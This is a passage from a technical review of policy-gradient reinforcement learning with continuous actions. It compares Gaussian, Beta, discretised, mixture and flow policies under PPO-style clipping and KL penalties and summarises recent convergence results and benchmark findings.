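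Suppose that the policy has narrowed to mean −0.9 and σ = 0.05. It then earns about 0.95 on average. An action of −0.79, just outside the interval, has z = 2.2 and an advantage of about −0.95. With a learning rate of 0.1, a minibatch of 32 and gradient steps directly on the mean, this one sample moves the mean by

0.1 × 0.95 × 2.2 / (0.05 × 32) ≈ 0.13

That takes it to −1.03, outside the interval. An exact KL-penalised update with fixed σ could not jump like this. If no advantage exceeds ρ in absolute value, then |J_σ′| is at most 0.8ρ/σ, so the mean moves by at most 0.8ηρ standard deviations. The jumps therefore come from using a fixed learning rate with a Gaussian policy.

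*RN-D* (Bian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a constant reward R, where the true gradient is zero. The mean squared gradient estimate for a Gaussian's mean is R²/σ² per action dimension, which is 400R² at σ = 0.05. For a softmax over a finite number of bins, it is always below R². The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one measures change per unit of action and the other change per unit of score. But they show that a learning rate that works early in training can become too large for a Gaussian later.

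### What the KL penalty fixed

In the narrow-reward test, the KL penalty prevented the collapse by pulling the policy back after a jump. The clipped objective pulls much more weakly because its gradient includes the probability ratio. If the mean has moved five standard deviations, the ratio for an action at the old mean is about 0.000004. The exact gradient of the KL penalty is β(m − m_old)/σ², which grows in size with distance. Without the KL penalty's pull, a narrow policy outside the interval rarely samples a rewarded action again.

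The KL penalty leaves the score unchanged, so large jumps can still happen. Its correction towards the old mean can also overshoot. With plain gradient steps, a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 1, each correction leaves the mean further from the old one when σ is below about 0.22.

The penalty also does not remove the trap in the two-peak test. Its gradient is zero at the old policy, so it cannot move the policy away from a local maximum of the smoothed reward. Hsu and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty for the narrow-reward and many-action tests but not for this one.

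Standard robotics benchmarks had not revealed the collapse because they clip actions to sensible ranges and their rewards mostly vary smoothly with the action. Many implementations also use one standard deviation for all states, which keeps it from shrinking quickly. A task that rewards a robot only for inserting a cable or stacking two blocks would give less protection against the collapse.

### First-order convergence with a fixed covariance

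For Gaussians with a fixed covariance, recent theory guarantees convergence to a point where the gradient vanishes. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization*, study a controller that samples sequences of future actions from a Gaussian, simulates their costs and shifts the mean towards the cheaper ones. Their algorithm reuses each batch of simulations for several updates with a clipped objective. Instead of the average cost, it minimises the free energy

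−τ log E[ exp(−cost/τ) ]

where the temperature τ determines how strongly the cheapest sequences dominate.

The paper proves that the smallest squared gradient in the first K updates shrinks at least as fast as 1/K. The main part of the proof shows that clipping changes the objective only by an amount proportional to the squared change in the mean, so clipping cannot cancel the first-order improvement from a small step. The theorem assumes bounded costs, exact expectations and near-exact maximisation of each clipped objective.

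Under such a guarantee, the policy can still stop at a local optimum. The choice of objective may matter more than the guarantee. In the two-peak problem, with the cost set to minus the reward, the standard unclipped step moves the mean to the average action under the reweighted density. Starting from 0 with σ = 1 and τ = 1, the mean moves to about 0.04, towards the worse peak. With τ = 0.1, it moves to about −0.71, past the valley and towards the better peak.

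### Guarantees over general action spaces

Other results allow the policy to have any suitable density, not only a Gaussian one. Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Mirror Descent Actor-Critic Methods for Entropy Regularised MDPs in General Spaces*, add a critic trained with temporal-difference steps.

The difficulty with continuous actions is a feedback loop between the policy and the critic. The objective includes a KL penalty towards a fixed reference distribution. With finitely many actions, this KL is bounded if the reference gives every action positive probability, but with continuous actions it can become infinite even if the reference has positive density everywhere. An inaccurate critic can make the policy more extreme, which increases the KL penalties that the critic has to predict. The resulting larger critic values make the policy more extreme still.

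Zorba and colleagues prove that one critic step per policy update keeps both stable if

32γ² < [ (1−γ)(1−√γ)λ ]²

where λ measures how well the critic's features can be told apart in the data. Since λ cannot exceed 1, the condition requires a discount factor below about 0.11, far from the usual 0.99. It is a sufficient condition, so training may well be stable outside it.

The stability proof holds for any discount factor if the number of critic steps per policy update grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of updates instead, convergence is geometric under an extra condition on which states the policies visit. At γ = 0.99, the formula for the logarithmic schedule begins with a factor of more than six billion. These results also assume that every policy's action values are linear in the critic's features.

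Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *PPO in the Fisher-Rao Geometry*, replace the KL penalty with the squared difference between the new and old densities, integrated over actions. They derive this penalty by applying the Fisher–Rao distance, which compares square roots of densities, to squared densities. For exact updates over all policies with square-integrable densities, they prove that the gap to any such policy shrinks as 1/n after n updates.

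They describe this rate as independent of the number of action dimensions. That number does not appear explicitly in the formula, but the formula does include the initial distance to the comparator. If the starting policy is uniform on an interval of length 1 and the comparator is uniform on a part of length w, the distance defined by the penalty is ½(1/w − 1) and the KL is log(1/w). At w = 0.001, these are about 500 and 6.9.

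The difference affects the rate when a single action is best. In a bandit whose reward changes by at most L per unit of action, a narrower comparator loses less reward but is further away. With the best width, the 1/n bound becomes one of order n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of dimensions, which is 1/√n in one dimension. With the KL penalty, the same argument gives d log(n)/n.

Lascu and colleagues also cover policies that are linear in their parameters, provided that the features can represent the advantages. Such classes are closed under mixture with the same mixing weight in every state. The paper's example with continuous actions is a weighted sum of Gaussians in which only the weights change, while the centres and widths stay fixed. But the paper normalises each Gaussian over actions separately in every state, which cancels the state-dependent factor, so the policy is the same in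 every state. Neither this class nor the theorem covers a Gaussian whose mean changes.

In their experiments, the new penalty scored an average of 4.4 on five simulated robotics tasks, compared with 5.4 for PPO. On six Atari games, it averaged 5.6, compared with 5.8 for PPO. The method is competitive, but there is no sign that its better theory improves its performance.

### Beta policies

A Beta distribution covers a bounded interval. When the interval is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the density is proportional to x^(α−1)(1−x)^(β−1), where α and β are shape parameters. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight. The distribution is uniform if α and β are both 1, and has a single peak if both are greater than 1.

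Hsu and colleagues found that clipped PPO with Beta policies succeeded in both one-dimensional tests. In the narrow-reward test, actions in the tails had much less influence on the gradient than under a Gaussian. In the two-peak test, the policy could start almost uniform over [−5, 5]. From a uniform start, the exact gradient raises β about three times as fast as α, which moves probability to the left, towards the better peak.

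This success depends partly on the areas under the two peaks, which are 1.78 for the better peak and 1.68 for the worse one. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that Beta policies also tend to choose a wide region of fairly high reward over a very narrow region containing the highest reward. Beta distributions are not closed under mixture, since the average of one concentrated near 0 and another concentrated near 1 has two peaks. Like Gaussians, they therefore do not meet the conditions of the convergence theorem.

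The practical results are more impressive. On the Humanoid task, PPO with the clipped objective earned about twice as much reward with Beta policies as with Gaussian ones after one million steps, averaged over ten runs. Beta policies also did better on several of the other seven robotics tasks and about equally well on the rest. With Beta policies, the KL penalty matched or beat clipping on most tasks, but not on Humanoid.

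Later work gives some support for Beta policies. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) cites a comparison by Petrazzini and Antonelo, in which Beta policies made PPO more stable and more successful at landing a simulated spacecraft and driving a simulated racing car. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) uses Beta policies for a four-legged robot on a skateboard, and reports that they make better use of the action range when rewards are sparse, while Gaussian policies may widen too much during exploration for a reward.

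Part of the benefit comes from keeping actions within the allowed range. A Gaussian sometimes produces actions outside the range, and clipping those actions biases the gradient. Some implementations instead squash the Gaussian into the range. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) studies how rewarding the entropy of the Gaussian before squashing can push the final actions towards the ends of the range.

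### Discretised actions

Dividing the action range into bins makes the number of actions finite. If every bin has its own free softmax score, the convergence theorem applies, and the only new error is the distance from the best action to the nearest bin.

The theorem covers policies that score every joint action separately, but these are impractical when actions have many dimensions. With 11 bins in each of Humanoid's 17 dimensions, there are about 5 × 10^17 joint actions. Implementations therefore usually choose the bin in each dimension independently, which requires only 187 scores per state. The theorem does not cover these policies because they are not closed under mixture, and they can get stuck in the same way as the two binary choices described earlier.

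Policies with independent bins nonetheless work well. Bian and colleagues report that their discretised policies learned faster and reached higher final rewards than standard Gaussian policies when trained with PPO, TRPO and a third algorithm on simulated walking and object manipulation. Their main comparison also changes the network's architecture, so it does not isolate the effect of the bins.

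*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) tested PPO on discrete action spaces of moderate size, mostly with between 300 and 6,000 joint choices. PPO did worse when it treated each combination as a separate action than when it split the action into parts. This fits with the difficulty of sampling rare actions, which the guarantee for exact advantages does not address. Closure under mixture is therefore a poor guide to which policy class will learn best from samples.

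### Mixtures, flows and diffusion

A mixture of Gaussians can keep some probability on several peaks. The class of such policies is closed under mixture if the number of components is unlimited, but not if it is capped at k, because averaging two policies with k components each can require 2k components.

A policy for a game may need several peaks, since an opponent can exploit a player who always acts the same way. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives the example of an equilibrium that plays −1 and 1 equally often, which no single Gaussian can approximate. The paper's algorithm learns the weights, means and standard deviations of a fixed number of Gaussian components. It uses clipped objectives and a KL penalty towards an anchor that it replaces periodically.

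The KL between two mixtures has no closed form, so Kubíček and colleagues penalise an upper bound, which is the KL between the two sets of weights plus a weighted sum of the KLs between matching components. The bound can be much larger than the true KL. For example, if two components with means of −1 and 1, equal weights and standard deviations of 0.1 swap places, the policy stays the same but the bound is 200. The penalty therefore discourages changes to the labelled components as well as to the policy itself.

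Despite this, the algorithm matched or beat the final strategies of an established method that adds one strategy at a time in games with several moves, using 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it played about as well as Slumbot, a strong poker program. In a game whose equilibrium mixes infinitely many actions, the method that keeps adding strategies came closer to the equilibrium. Kubíček and colleagues prove convergence for single Gaussians under conditions that include a strong enough penalty, but the proof does not extend to mixtures.

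Diffusion and flow policies are even more flexible. They turn random noise into an action through a series of learned steps, and the resulting distribution can have many peaks. *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) combines a flow policy with mirror descent. However, even a flexible class may not be closed under mixture, because a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the average of two policies it can represent separately.

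The empirical comparison is also unsettled. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares flow, diffusion and Gaussian policies and warns that the published studies differ substantially in benchmarks and evaluation methods. Li and colleagues' theoretical analysis of parameterised policies requires log-probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters. They leave diffusion policies, which define action probabilities only implicitly, as an open problem that may need different mathematical tools.
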